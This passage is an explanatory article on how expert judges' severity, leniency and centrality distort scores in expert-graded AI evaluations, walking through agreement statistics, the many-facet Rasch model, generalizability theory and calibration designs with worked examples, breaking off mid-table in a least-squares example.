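# Rater severity and leniency when domain experts score the behavior of AI models

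## What it means for an expert to score a model strictly or leniently

Developers who want to know whether an AI model gives sound medical advice or follows the standards of the legal profession often ask a physician or a lawyer to score its responses. The scores depend on the scorer as well as the quality of the responses, because some experts mark more strictly than others. Severity is a judge's steady tendency to give lower scores than other judges give to work of the same quality, and leniency is the steady tendency to give higher ones. A judge here is anyone who scores responses; researchers also use the terms rater, examiner, marker and coder.

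The problem predates AI; the economist Francis Edgeworth wrote about the "element of chance" in competitive examinations in 1890. Eckes (2017) notes in *Rater effects* that researchers generally regard severity as the most pervasive and damaging of the distortions that judges introduce. It is harder to ignore in AI evaluation. Large testing companies employ many trained, long-serving judges, so a few strict ones make little difference. AI developers often hire experts for short projects, as Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) point out in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, and in a small pool each judge's habits have more effect on the results.

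### How an expert-graded evaluation works

The evaluator sends a set of prompts, such as patients' questions or clients' problems, to every model under test and collects the responses. Experts score the responses with a rubric, a written guide that lists what a good response contains or describes what each score means. The evaluator then averages the raw scores, meaning the scores as the experts gave them, into one result per model. If the prompts span several domains, or fields of expertise, each model gets one result per domain.

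Several current evaluations of safety and professional conduct rely on experts in this way. In Bentley, Belli and colleagues' *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations for VERA-MH, a test of how chatbots handle users at risk of suicide. They rated each conversation on five dimensions, including whether the chatbot noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human care. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses involving serious mental health situations. For *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026), attorneys read chatbot transcripts and wrote opinions on whether the advice met the standards of legal practice.

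An expert's strictness can affect scores before any scoring begins, through the criteria the expert writes. For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) recruited 38 professionals in chemistry, physics, finance and consulting. For each task, one of them wrote the prompt, then some 15 to 60 criteria for a good answer, and then marked three models' responses yes or no on every criterion. Someone with high standards can lower the scores both by writing demanding criteria and by reading the responses ungenerously, although reviewers checked each stage. If an LLM judge (a language model that scores responses) does the marking instead, the expert can lower the scores only through the criteria. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) used an LLM judge for 1,100 tasks in law and finance, but human experts still wrote the criteria and gave each a weight between −10 and 10.

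In *SoK*, a review of legal grading, Nagl (2026) finds that rubrics raise agreement between human judges, especially when the rubrics are written for the particular task and the judges have had training or seen examples. But judges who share a rubric still differ in severity and interpret the same criterion differently. The three psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (2026) agreed poorly even with a calibrated rubric.

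### Severity and other judge effects

Suppose that most qualified judges would give a response a 4 out of 5. A severe judge gives it a 3, and takes about a point off other responses too. Eckes describes severity in relative terms, as scoring consistently too low compared with a group of judges or with benchmark ratings. The severe judge is not necessarily mistaken. A lawyer who marks lower than four colleagues may have spotted a risk that all four missed, and Eckes warns that judges can agree closely and still be inaccurate. German examination law even leaves room for severity. Nagl explains that each examiner sets a personal standard for a task and must apply it equally to every script, but the law does not require examiners to share one standard.

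Severity differs from random inconsistency because it is steady. A tired or hurried judge may give a 3 today to a response that would have earned a 4 yesterday, but such errors go in both directions and tend to cancel in an average. If single scores have a standard deviation of one point, the average of 100 independent scores has a standard error of 0.1, and the average of 400 has a standard error of 0.05. Averaging does not remove severity, so a judge who marks half a point lower than another will still be half a point lower after 400 responses.

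Centrality is a judge's tendency to keep to the middle of the scale. It is easy to confuse with severity when the responses are good, because a judge who avoids the top score lowers a strong model's average. The same judge also raises a weak model's average, which a severe judge would not do. Centrality therefore shrinks the differences between models, whereas severity lowers all their averages by about the same amount, at least away from the ends of the scale.

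The halo effect occurs when a rater's impression of one quality of a response influences their scores on separate criteria for that same response. A clinician who likes a chatbot's warm tone, for example, may also give it high marks for detecting risk and for pointing to crisis services. When this happens, scores on five criteria provide little more information than a single score.

Judges can also be severe or lenient only in particular cases. A lawyer may mark contract questions about as strictly as colleagues do but be harsh whenever a response omits a disclaimer. Eckes calls this rater bias, or differential rater functioning, and it can depend on the topic, the criterion or the group the work belongs to. In AI evaluation, this bias is especially troublesome if it depends on the model. A judge who dislikes one model's long bulleted answers will mark down that model but not its competitor,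 and an estimate of the judge's overall severity will not reveal the difference.

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein gave these differences more general names in their book *Noise*. Level noise consists of the steady differences between judges, which is to say differences in severity. Pattern noise consists of the differences that depend on the case. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies the book to radiation oncology, gives the relation between them:

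system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

The components add as squares, so level noise of 0.6 points and pattern noise of 0.8 points make a total of 1.0, and removing all the level noise would only reduce the total to 0.8. This scheme counts occasion noise, the variation in one person's judgments from day to day, as part of pattern noise. If every judge scores every response only once, analysts cannot tell a lawyer's settled dislike of missing disclaimers from the effect of a bad afternoon. To separate the two, they would need the same lawyer to score the same response again.

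### Measuring disagreement between judges

The simplest statistic is exact agreement, the percentage of responses to which two judges give the same score. It is easy to read and often flattering, because judges who use a few scores most of the time will match fairly often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If p_o is the observed share of matches, and p_e the share that chance would produce given how often each judge uses each score, then

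κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. OpenAI reports that its experts agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. If both judges in a pair called half of the responses desirable, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and kappa would be 0.42 to 0.54. If both called 80% desirable, chance agreement would be 68%, and kappa would be only 0.09 to 0.28. The percentages are therefore hard to interpret without the base rate. They also can't be compared with the 0.77 that Bentley and colleagues report for their clinicians, because that figure is a Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance.

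Weighted kappa treats small disagreements between judges as less serious than large ones. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish calculated it for people's ratings of machine-written news summaries on a 7-point scale. On factual accuracy, two judges gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time, but weighted kappa was only 0.50. The researchers attributed this gap to the heavy use of high scores.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, takes a different approach. It is the share of the variance in scores that reflects differences between the things scored. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, treat each score as the sum of an overall mean, the quality of the response, the judge's steady bias and a remainder. The remainder holds both random error and the judge's reactions to particular cases. Two versions of the ICC follow from this:

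ICC(2,1) = response variance / (response variance + judge variance + remainder variance)

ICC(3,1) = response variance / (response variance + remainder variance)

ICC(2,1) measures absolute agreement, while ICC(3,1) measures consistency and leaves the judges' steady biases out of the denominator. An invented example with three judges and five responses shows how much this matters.

| Response | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
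|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

Judge 2 ranks the responses in the same order as Judge 1 but scores each one point lower. Judge 3 has the same average as Judge 1 but scores two of the five responses a point higher and two a point lower.

| Pair | Exact agreement | Cohen's kappa | ICC(2,1) | ICC(3,1) |
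|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges 1 and 2 | 0% | −0.25 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Judges 1 and 3 | 20% | −0.11 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

For Judges 1 and 2, the response variance is 1.3, the judge variance is 0.5 and the remainder is zero. ICC(2,1) is therefore 1.3/1.8, or 0.72, and ICC(3,1) is 1.00, even though the two judges never gave the same score. All of their disagreement is level noise. Judges 1 and 3 do not differ in severity. Their disagreement is all pattern noise or error, and their two ICCs are close together. ICC(2,1) is slightly higher because, with so few responses, the estimate of the judge variance falls just below zero. Kappa is negative for both pairs and does not show that the causes of disagreement differ. Liljequist and colleagues therefore recommend calculating both ICCs, because a consistency value well above the agreement value is a sign of steady bias.

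How much severity or leniency matters depends on the decision the scores are used for. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* makes this distinction for studies in which people rate photographs. Differences in raters' overall level do little harm to a ranking based on average ratings, but they matter when researchers select the faces above a fixed score. Likewise, a developer can tolerate a good deal of severity when choosing the better of two models scored by the same physicians, but not when a model must average 4.0 to be released.

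An ICC depends on how much the responses differ in quality. If the response variance in the table were 0.25 instead of 1.3, the same one-point gap between Judges 1 and 2 would give an ICC(2,1) of 0.33. An ICC also depends on whether it describes one judge or the average of a panel. When 17 American law professors graded the same essays in a 1968 study that Nagl cites, a single professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, and the mean of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96.

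### When each domain has one judge

All of these statistics need at least two judges who scored the same responses, and many evaluations do not have them. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* had two attorneys for personal injury but only one each for immigration and foreclosure. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026), a single clinician gave 56 responses an average safety score of 3.52, but a second clinician might have given them an average of 3.0 or 4.0.

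The difficulty grows when evaluators compare domains. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, assigned seven members of a law faculty one subject each and had them score 189 answers on a 100-point scale. The answers came from three models released in 2024 and 2025, each prompted in three ways. The nine combinations of model and prompt averaged 36.9 in constitutional law and 9.2 in civil law, and every combination scored lower in civil law. The models may well have been weaker in civil law, but the civil law expert may also have marked harder. No expert scored a second subject, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

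For the study, a single law graduate also checked the statutes and precedents cited in all seven subjects, and found that 24.7% of the citations were false in civil law and 20.6% in constitutional law. That gap is much smaller than the gap in scores, but examiners also mark down other faults, so the check does not settle the matter.

In a simpler, hypothetical case, one physician and one lawyer each score 100 responses from Model A and 100 from Model B on a scale from 1 to 5. The physician scores only medical responses and the lawyer only legal ones.

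| | Medicine (physician) | Law (lawyer) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Model B | 4.0 | 2.9 |

Model A's average score is 0.7 points lower in law than in medicine, which could mean that the model is worse at law or that the lawyer is stricter. If the two experts are equally strict, the model's legal responses are weaker. If the lawyer scores work of the same standard 0.7 points lower than the physician would, the model is equally good in both domains. If the lawyer is a full point stricter, the model is better at law.

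## How the many-facet Rasch model separates severity from quality

Examination researchers have worked on this ambiguity for decades, because candidates for the same qualification often face different examiners. Their usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, in which each score depends on the quality of the response, the difficulty of the criterion and the severity of the judge. Linacre (1989) developed it in *Many-faceted Rasch measurement*, a University of Chicago dissertation, by extending a model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. In Rasch's model, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the person's ability and the question's difficulty, and Linacre added the judge's severity as a further factor.

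### The equation

The equation compares each score with the score just below it:

ln(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − β − α − τ_k

Here p_k is the probability that the judge gives the response a score of k, and p_(k−1) is the probability of the next score down. Their ratio is the odds of the higher score. The natural logarithm of these odds is their value in logits. Even odds are 0 logits, and each additional logit multiplies the odds by about 2.72.

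The first term on the right, θ, is the quality of the response. In an examination it is the candidate's proficiency, and in an AI evaluation an analyst can estimate one θ for each response or one for each AI model. The term β is the difficulty of the criterion. For instance, most chatbots may mention a crisis line while few ask a user about access to weapons, so the second criterion would have a higher β. The term α is the severity of the judge. Because α is subtracted, a severe judge lowers the odds of the higher score at every step of the scale.

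The last term, τ_k, is the threshold for score k. It lets some steps be harder than others, as when judges give a 4 readily but reserve a 5 for exceptional work. A scale with five scores has four thresholds. When quality equals the sum of difficulty, severity and threshold, the right-hand side is zero and the judge is as likely to give k as k − 1.

### A worked example

Suppose a physician and a lawyer each score a response of quality 1.0 on a criterion of difficulty 0. The thresholds for scores 2, 3, 4 and 5 are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The physician is lenient (severity −0.5) and the lawyer is severe (severity +0.5).

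For the physician, the log-odds of a 5 over a 4 are 1.0 − 0 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0, so the two scores are equally likely. For the lawyer, they are 1.0 − 0 − 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, so a 5 is 0.37 times as likely as a 4. The log-odds of a 2, 3, 4 and 5, each over the score just below it, are 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the physician and 2, 1, 0 and −1 for the lawyer.

Converting these log-odds to probabilities requires a weight for each score. Score 1 has a weight of 1, and each higher score's weight is the previous score's weight multiplied by e raised to the log-odds for that step. The physician's weights are 1, 20.1, 148.4, 403.4 and 403.4, which add up to about 976. The lawyer's are 1, 7.4, 20.1, 20.1 and 7.4, which add up to about 56. Dividing each weight by its total gives the probabilities.

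| Score | Physician (severity −0.5) | Lawyer (severity +0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 2.1% | 13.2% |
| 3 | 15.2% | 35.9% |
| 4 | 41.3% | 35.9% |
| 5 | 41.3% | 13.2% |
| Expected score | 4.22 | 3.46 |

These expected scores are close to Model A's averages of 4.2 in medicine and 3.5 in law. A one-logit difference in severity would therefore produce the whole gap if the medical and legal responses were equally good. A one-logit difference in quality would produce the same gap if the judges were equally strict.

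### Why the model uses logits

The same difference in severity changes the expected score by a different number of points depending on the quality of the response. When the quality is 1.0, the lawyer's expected score is 0.76 points below the physician's. When it is 0, the physician's expected score is 3.46 and the lawyer's is 2.54, a gap of 0.91. When it is 3.0, the expected scores are 4.87 and 4.67, and the gap shrinks to 0.20 because both judges are close to the top of the scale. Adding 0.76 points to all the lawyer's scores would therefore correct too little for middling responses and far too much for excellent ones. In logits, the difference between the two judges is 1.0 at every level of quality.

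Scores are also ordinal. They show which rating is higher, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be the same size as the step from 4 to 5. The thresholds let the analyst estimate the size of each step from the data. Logits are therefore more suitable than raw scores for adding and subtracting, as long as the judges behave roughly as the equation assumes.

The logit scale has no natural zero, so adding 1 to the quality of every response and 1 to the severity of every judge leaves all the predictions the same. The analyst therefore has to fix the origin, usually by setting the average severity, the average difficulty and the sum of the thresholds to 0 and leaving the qualities free. Severity is then relative to the panel. A judge at +0.5 is half a logit stricter than the average of the judges in the analysis, and that value would change if the evaluator replaced some of the other judges.

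### Estimating severity from shared responses

Suppose two judges score the same response independently, and one gives it a 5 while the other gives it a 4. The log-odds of a 5 over a 4 are θ − β − α₁ − τ₅ for Judge 1 and θ − β − α₂ − τ₅ for Judge 2. Subtracting the second from the first leaves α₂ − α₁, because the quality, difficulty and threshold are the same for both judges. The odds that Judge 1 gave the 5 are therefore e^(α₂ − α₁), however good the response was.

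The same holds for every pair of neighboring scores, so an analyst can pool the pairs. If two judges differ by one point on 80 responses, and Judge 1 gave the higher score on 60 of them, the ratio is 3 to 1 and Judge 2 is about ln 3 = 1.1 logits more severe. Rasch researchers value this cancellation highly because the comparison of the judges then doesn't depend on whether they saw strong or weak work.

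Most data sets have more than two judges and many missing scores. Linacre wrote a program called Facets to handle them, and its publisher, Winsteps, describes the data as a set of simultaneous equations, one for each score. There are more scores than unknowns, so the program estimates the qualities, difficulties and severities that make the observed scores most likely. At the solution, each judge's predicted total equals the total the judge gave. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* points out that analysts do not have to fill in missing scores. Two judges need not even have scored the same response, as long as a chain of other judges and responses connects them.

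*A Facets Model for Judgmental Scoring* (Linacre, Wright and Lunz, 1990) describes such a chain in a certification examination for histotechnologists, who prepare tissue for the microscope. Fifteen judges scored 287 candidates on 15 items, each scored from 0 to 3 points. Only one judge scored each piece of work, but three judges divided each candidate's items among them, the trios varied from candidate to candidate, and every judge rotated through all the items. The judges' severities ranged from −0.35 to 0.51 logits, with standard errors of about 0.1.

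The differences between these well-trained judges were large enough to matter for some candidates. One candidate with a raw total of 25 out of 45 had an estimated ability of 0.43 logits, and another with a total of 33 had 0.41, because the first had drawn severe judges and the second lenient ones. The standard errors were around 0.27 logits, so the two were probably about equally able, but a pass mark of 30 raw points would have failed the first and passed the second.

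### Fair averages

Logits are awkward to report to people used to a scale from 1 to 5, so analysts convert the estimates back into a "fair average". Winsteps' *Fair average* defines this as the average score to expect in a standardized setting. They keep the estimated quality, set severity and difficulty to their averages, and calculate the expected score as before. In the worked example, the response with a quality of 1.0 has a fair average of 3.87, whether the lenient physician or the severe lawyer scored it.

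In a chapter of the Council of Europe's *Reference Supplement to the Manual for Relating Language Examinations* (2009), Thomas Eckes applied the method to a German test for foreign applicants to universities. Eighteen trained judges scored 307 essays on three criteria, using a scale from 2 to 5, and two judges read each essay. The judges' severities ran from −2.24 to 2.40 logits, a span about a third as wide as the range of the candidates' proficiency. For essays of the same quality, the most severe judge's scores were about 1.2 points lower than the most lenient judge's.

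| Candidate | Severity of the two judges | Raw average | Fair average | Change of level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 2.09 and 2.40 | 4.33 | 4.84 | 4 to 5 |
| 059 | −1.00 and −2.01 | 4.50 | 4.12 | 5 to 4 |
| 213 | 2.09 and −2.01 | 3.83 | 3.88 | none |

The two strictest judges on the panel scored Candidate 111. One of the strictest judges gave Candidate 213 scores of 3, 3 and 3, and one of the most lenient gave 5, 5 and 4, so their severities canceled out. Raw and fair averages correlated at 0.96 across all 307 candidates, but 53 candidates would have moved up or down a level if fair averages had replaced raw ones.

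The judges' raw averages were a poor guide to their severity. Two judges had nearly the same raw average, 3.48 and 3.45, but after adjustment for the quality of the essays each had received, their averages were 3.94 and 3.15. The first judge was lenient and had read weak essays, while the second was severe and had read strong ones. An AI developer who compares experts' average scores could misjudge their severity in the same way if the experts scored different responses.

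A fair average has two limitations. Its precision depends on the data behind it, and with six scores per candidate, the standard errors in the table's cases were about 0.8 logits. It also corrects only for differences from the panel's average severity, so if all the judges are too harsh, the fair averages will be too low. Agreement between judges does not rule this out. The two strictest judges in the German test gave the same level to 12 of the 20 essays they shared, one of the highest rates of any pair, because they were harsh in the same way. The Council of Europe chapter suggests using benchmark ratings when there is reason to suspect that the whole group is too harsh or too lenient.

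### Fit statistics and separation reliability

The adjustment assumes that each judge's severity or leniency is consistent. Fit statistics test this by comparing every score with the one the equation predicts. The standardized residual is the observed score minus the expected score, divided by the predicted standard deviation. For the lawyer in the worked example, the expected score is 3.46 and the standard deviation is 0.94. If the lawyer gives the response a 1, the residual is −2.6. Analysts usually treat residuals above 2 or below −2 as unexpected.

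Outfit is the average of a judge's squared residuals, and it is sensitive to a few wild scores from an otherwise regular judge. Infit is a weighted version that counts a residual more when the predicted variance is larger, so a general pattern of irregular scoring affects it more than one or two outliers do. Both have an expected value of 1. Higher values mean the judge's scores vary more than the equation predicts, and lower values mean they vary less. Linacre suggested accepting values from 0.5 to 1.5, while other researchers prefer 0.7 to 1.3.

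In the German test, the judge with the worst fit had an infit of 1.39, which meets the first standard but not the second. The most severe judge had an infit of 0.93 and was very consistent. Adjustment works best when a judge is severe but consistent. A low infit is harder to interpret because it can mean that a judge keeps to the middle of the scale, gives every criterion the same score because of a halo effect, or confers with a colleague.

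Separation reliability concerns the panel as a whole. It is the share of the variance in estimated severities that is not due to estimation error:

R = (observed variance of severities − average error variance) / observed variance of severities

The name is confusing because a high reliability is usually good, but here it means that the judges reliably differ. Winsteps' *Inter-rater and intra-rater Reliability* therefore recommends a value close to 0 for judges. The value for the German test was 0.98.

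Reliability can be high even when judges differ little in severity, because error variance falls as judges score more work. The histotechnology judges' severities had a standard deviation of 0.24 logits and errors of about 0.09, which gives a reliability of roughly 0.85. In the German test, the standard deviation was about 1.4 logits, nearly six times as large. Evaluators who want to know whether severity matters should look at the spread in logits, or preferably in score points, alongside the reliability.

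The equation also predicts how often two judges should agree. For the response in the worked example, the physician and the lawyer would give the same score 26% of the time. Two judges with a severity of 0 would agree only 32% of the time. Judges can therefore be equally severe and still seldom give the same score, so Winsteps advises comparing the observed agreement rate with the predicted one. When the two are close, the judges are behaving as independent experts. A rate below the prediction is common among untrained judges.

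### Judges who use the scale differently

The basic equation gives all judges the same thresholds, so it can't represent centrality. Linacre and colleagues describe a variant that gives each judge j a separate set:

ln(p_k / p_(k−1)) = θ − β − α_j − τ_jk

If a judge's thresholds are far apart, the middle scores cover a wide range of quality. For example, a judge of average severity might have thresholds of −2.25, −0.75, 0.75 and 2.25, which are 1.5 times as far apart as those in the worked example. This judge gives a response of quality 1.0 a 5 only 13% of the time, compared with 26% for a judge with the original thresholds, and the expected score is 3.65 instead of 3.87. For a response of quality −1.0, the expected score is 2.35 instead of 2.13.

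Eckes and Jin (2021), in *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, used a version with fewer parameters. They kept one common set of thresholds and multiplied it by a centrality parameter for each judge, so the judge in the last paragraph would have a value of 1.5. Among the 18 judges of the German test, the estimates ranged from 0.69 to 1.44. Centrality and severity were only moderately correlated (−0.52), and in a second panel of 12 judges they were not significantly related. Low infit, a traditional warning sign, was a weak indicator of centrality, and the spread of a judge's own thresholds was a much better one.

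Accounting for centrality made little difference to most candidates. Proficiency estimates from the two models correlated at 0.997, and candidates moved by an average of four places out of 307. But if a university had admitted only the top 20, three of them would have lost their places under the simpler model. The histotechnology examination gave a similar result. Candidates' ranks under common and judge-specific thresholds correlated at 0.998. Adjusting for severity had a larger effect, with a correlation of 0.976 between raw scores and severity-adjusted measures.

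Separate thresholds also require more data. A common rule of thumb is to have at least 10 observations of each score, and with separate thresholds an analyst needs that many from every judge. One of the histotechnology judges gave the lowest score only once in 160 ratings, so the estimate of that judge's lowest threshold depended on that one rating. Expert panels that evaluate AI models will often have this problem, because good models rarely get the lowest scores.

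### Severity that varies, and judges who differ in consistency

Even with separate thresholds, the model gives each judge a single severity for all criteria, all responses and the whole scoring period. In the German data, however, judges were harsh on one criterion and generous on another. Eckes compared observed and predicted scores for all 54 combinations of a judge and a criterion and found substantial discrepancies in 10 of them (18.5%). Only 3.9% of the combinations of a judge and a candidate showed such discrepancies, about as many as expected by chance, although with three scores per combination the test could detect only large ones.

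Analysts can add an interaction term to the equation to capture such patterns, including a judge's bias against one AI model. The bias term is informative only if several judges score the same models, because otherwise analysts can't distinguish the bias from a real weakness of the model.

Judges also differ in consistency. Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, added a multiplier for each judge and another for each task:

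ln(p_k / p_(k−1)) = a_i a_j (θ − β_i − α_j − τ_jk)

Small differences in quality change the odds a great deal when a judge's consistency a_j is high. Scores from a judge with low consistency are closer to random, and the estimation gives them less weight. Uto and Ueno simulated 10 judges and, for some of them, replaced half the scores with random ones. With six such judges, the average error in estimated ability was 0.18 standard deviations under the generalized model and 0.26 under a model with judge-specific thresholds but equal consistency.

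The gains were smaller with real judges. Thirty-four university students wrote essays and scored one another's work, and Uto and Ueno checked how well ability estimates from different random subsets of the scores agreed. With five scores per student, the correlation was 0.60 for plain averages, 0.62 for the model with equal consistency and 0.65 for the generalized model. With ten scores, the correlations were 0.72, 0.76 and 0.77. The comparison somewhat favors the complex models, because the researchers estimated the judges' characteristics from the full data before drawing the subsets, while an evaluator with only five scores per response would have to estimate everything from those scores.

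Newer work models how judges change over time. Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026), in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, object that most models treat severity as constant across the people being rated and ignore the order of the ratings. Their model gives each judge a separate severity for each criterion and a separate reaction to each person. The variance of those reactions measures how evenly the judge treats different people. In the dynamic version, the reaction to one person can depend on the quality of the previous person's work, as when a mediocre essay looks worse after an excellent one. How sharply a judge distinguishes good work from bad can also change smoothly during the session, through practice or fatigue.

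These effects are plausible for experts who read dozens of chatbot transcripts in a row. Evaluators can remove part of the problem without statistical modeling by shuffling the responses separately for each judge, so that no AI model regularly follows a stronger one. Shuffling does not remove a judge's reaction to a particular response. An analyst needs scores on several criteria to estimate that reaction.

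### The Rasch reply

The Rasch approach, according to Winsteps, starts with the quantity being measured and treats scores that don't fit the model as a distorted picture of it. Statisticians usually assume that the data are right and look for a model to explain them. Misfit can still reveal something important, such as students' lack of interest or an error in the scoring key. The right response is to investigate the judge or repair the rubric instead of adding parameters to make the model fit.

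This position has a mathematical basis. In the basic model, quality cancels out when two judges' scores for the same response are compared, so one judge is more severe than the other by the same amount at every level of quality. If judges differ in consistency, quality no longer cancels. Judge 1 may be stricter than Judge 2 with good responses and more lenient with poor ones, so "the severity of Judge 1" no longer has a single meaning. The total of a response's scores also no longer contains all the information about its quality, because a more consistent judge's scores count for more.

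The reply is most convincing when the evaluator can act on the misfit by talking to the judge, rewriting a criterion or collecting new scores. It is less helpful when a project has ended and its few experts have moved on. The evaluator then has to use the existing scores, and a model that gives less weight to an erratic judge may do better than one that treats all judges as equally consistent. It is reasonable to fit the basic model first, examine the misfit, and adopt a more complex model only if the data can support it and it changes the conclusions.

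### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963, instead estimates how much of the variance in scores comes from each source, such as responses, judges, criteria and their combinations. The intraclass correlations in the previous section are simple cases of this approach. The theory treats the judges in a study as a sample from a larger population and estimates how much the results would change with a different sample.

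For the first two judges in the earlier invented example, a single judge's scores had an ICC(2,1) of 1.3/1.8, or 0.72. Averaging the scores of several judges divides the judge variance of 0.5 by the number of judges. Two judges would give 1.3/1.55, or 0.84, and four would give 1.3/1.425, or 0.91. An evaluator can use such figures to decide whether additional experts are worth their fees.

A generalizability analysis would show that judges in the German test differed a great deal, but it does not correct individual scores, so Candidate 111 would keep the raw average of 4.33. The many-facet Rasch model estimates the severity of the candidate's two judges and raises the result to 4.84. To make this correction, it relies on stronger assumptions about how judges produce scores than a generalizability analysis does.

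Winsteps says the choice between generalizability analysis and many-facet Rasch analysis depends on what organizations want from their judges. School systems that grade essays want interchangeable markers. If a generalizability analysis shows that the remaining variation is small, administrators see little need to adjust individual results. In medicine, where most Facets users worked as of 2009, judges act as independent experts and are often assigned irregularly, and each pass or fail matters. Expert-graded AI evaluations resemble the medical case because they use small panels of independent professionals.

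## Why one judge per domain cannot be corrected from the scores alone

Candidate 111's score could be corrected because the judges in the German test had essays in common, so the analysis could compare each judge with the others. If one physician scores all the medical responses and one lawyer scores all the legal ones, they have no responses in common, and no program can estimate from their scores how much stricter one is than the other, even if each scores many more responses in their own field.

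### The proof

In the many-facet Rasch model, the log-odds of each score over the one below it are θ − β − α − τ_k. Let α_L be the lawyer's severity, and suppose that the lawyer is stricter by c logits and that every legal response is better by c logits:

(θ + c) − β − (α_L + c) − τ_k = θ − β − α_L − τ_k

The two constants cancel, so every possible score is as likely as before. The medical scores do not involve the lawyer. A strict lawyer with good responses and a lenient lawyer with poor ones therefore fit the scores equally well, however many legal responses are scored. In statistical terms, the difference between the domains is not identified.

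Setting the average severity to 0 removes only one free constant, but each domain has its own. An analyst can still raise the lawyer's severity by c, lower the physician's by c, and adjust the qualities in each domain so that the predicted scores stay the same. Criteria written for a single domain add another unknown, because harder legal criteria would lower the legal scores just as a stricter lawyer would.

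Hiring more judges within each domain does not identify the difference either. If three lawyers score the same legal responses, the analyst can see how they differ from one another, but the constant c can still shift all three together. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish argue that in AI evaluation generally, several ratings per response are not enough if no one outside a group of judges scores that group's material.

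### Connected designs

A graph shows whether a set of scores has this problem. It has a dot for every judge and every response, and a line between each judge and each response that judge scored. The design is connected if the lines lead from any dot to any other, which means that a chain of shared responses joins any two judges. In the example, the graph has two separate pieces, or components, one medical and one legal, and each has its own free constant.

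A design can connect all its raters even if each one scores only a few items. For *There's More to Groove than Bass in Electronic Dance Music*, 99 people each rated four music samples. Each person shared two samples with the previous rater and two with the next, and the last rater shared two with the first. This formed a ring that linked all the raters, even though most pairs had no samples in common.

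Large examinations are often connected without anyone having planned it, though the connection can be fragile. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* analyzed 142,030 marks from a British clinical examination for physicians and found that the full data set was connected, as were three different sets of three sittings. Of the two pairs of sittings tested, one was connected and the other split into 19 separate subsets. Marks from a single station were also disconnected.

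Economists have the same problem when they divide wages into a part due to the worker and a part due to the firm. Only workers who change employers link one firm to another. Jochmans and Weidner explain in *Fixed-Effect Regressions on Network Data* (2016) that each component of a disconnected graph needs its own normalization, and economists usually analyze only the largest component. Software can find the components with a standard graph algorithm. It can also count them using the Laplacian, a matrix built from the graph, because the number of components equals the number of its zero eigenvalues (*Ridge Estimation of High Dimensional Two-Way Fixed Effect Regression*, 2026).

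A Rasch analysis requires a chain of shared responses, but the chain is not always enough. Winsteps' *Subset connectedness*, a page of the manual for the Facets program, gives a condition that guarantees a unique solution. For any two judges, each must have scored higher than the other at least once, either directly or through a chain of other comparisons. Estimation can fail if one judge always scores in the upper half of the scale and the other always in the lower half.

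### Calibrating judges by least squares

A simpler model than Rasch's makes the role of connection easy to see. MacKay, Kenna and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration with confidence*, treat the score s that judge a gives to response o as a sum:

s_ao = v_o + b_a + error

Here v_o is the value of the response and b_a is the judge's bias in score points. The bias is severity with the sign reversed, so a positive bias means leniency. The statistician Ronald Fisher used the same sum for crop trials. MacKay and colleagues added a weight for each score, c_ao, which increases with the judge's confidence. If the judge puts the uncertainty of a score at σ points, the weight is 1/σ².

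The method chooses the values and biases that minimize the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ c_ao (s_ao − v_o − b_a)². At the minimum, they satisfy two sets of equations:

v_o = Σ_a c_ao (s_ao − b_a) / Σ_a c_ao

b_a = Σ_o c_ao (s_ao − v_o) / Σ_o c_ao

A response's value is the average of its scores after subtracting each judge's bias. A judge's bias is the average amount by which the judge's scores exceed the values of the responses they scored. Adding a constant to every value and subtracting it from every bias gives another solution, so MacKay and colleagues require the biases to sum to zero. This leaves exactly one solution if the graph linking judges to the responses they scored is connected.

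In this invented example, three equally confident judges score six responses on a 10-point scale.

| Response | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Calibrated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | | | 6.50 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | | 7.75 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 | | 5.25 |
| 4 | | 7 | 6 | 7.25 |
| 5 | | 6 | 4 | 5.75 |
| 6 | | | 6 | 7.50 |

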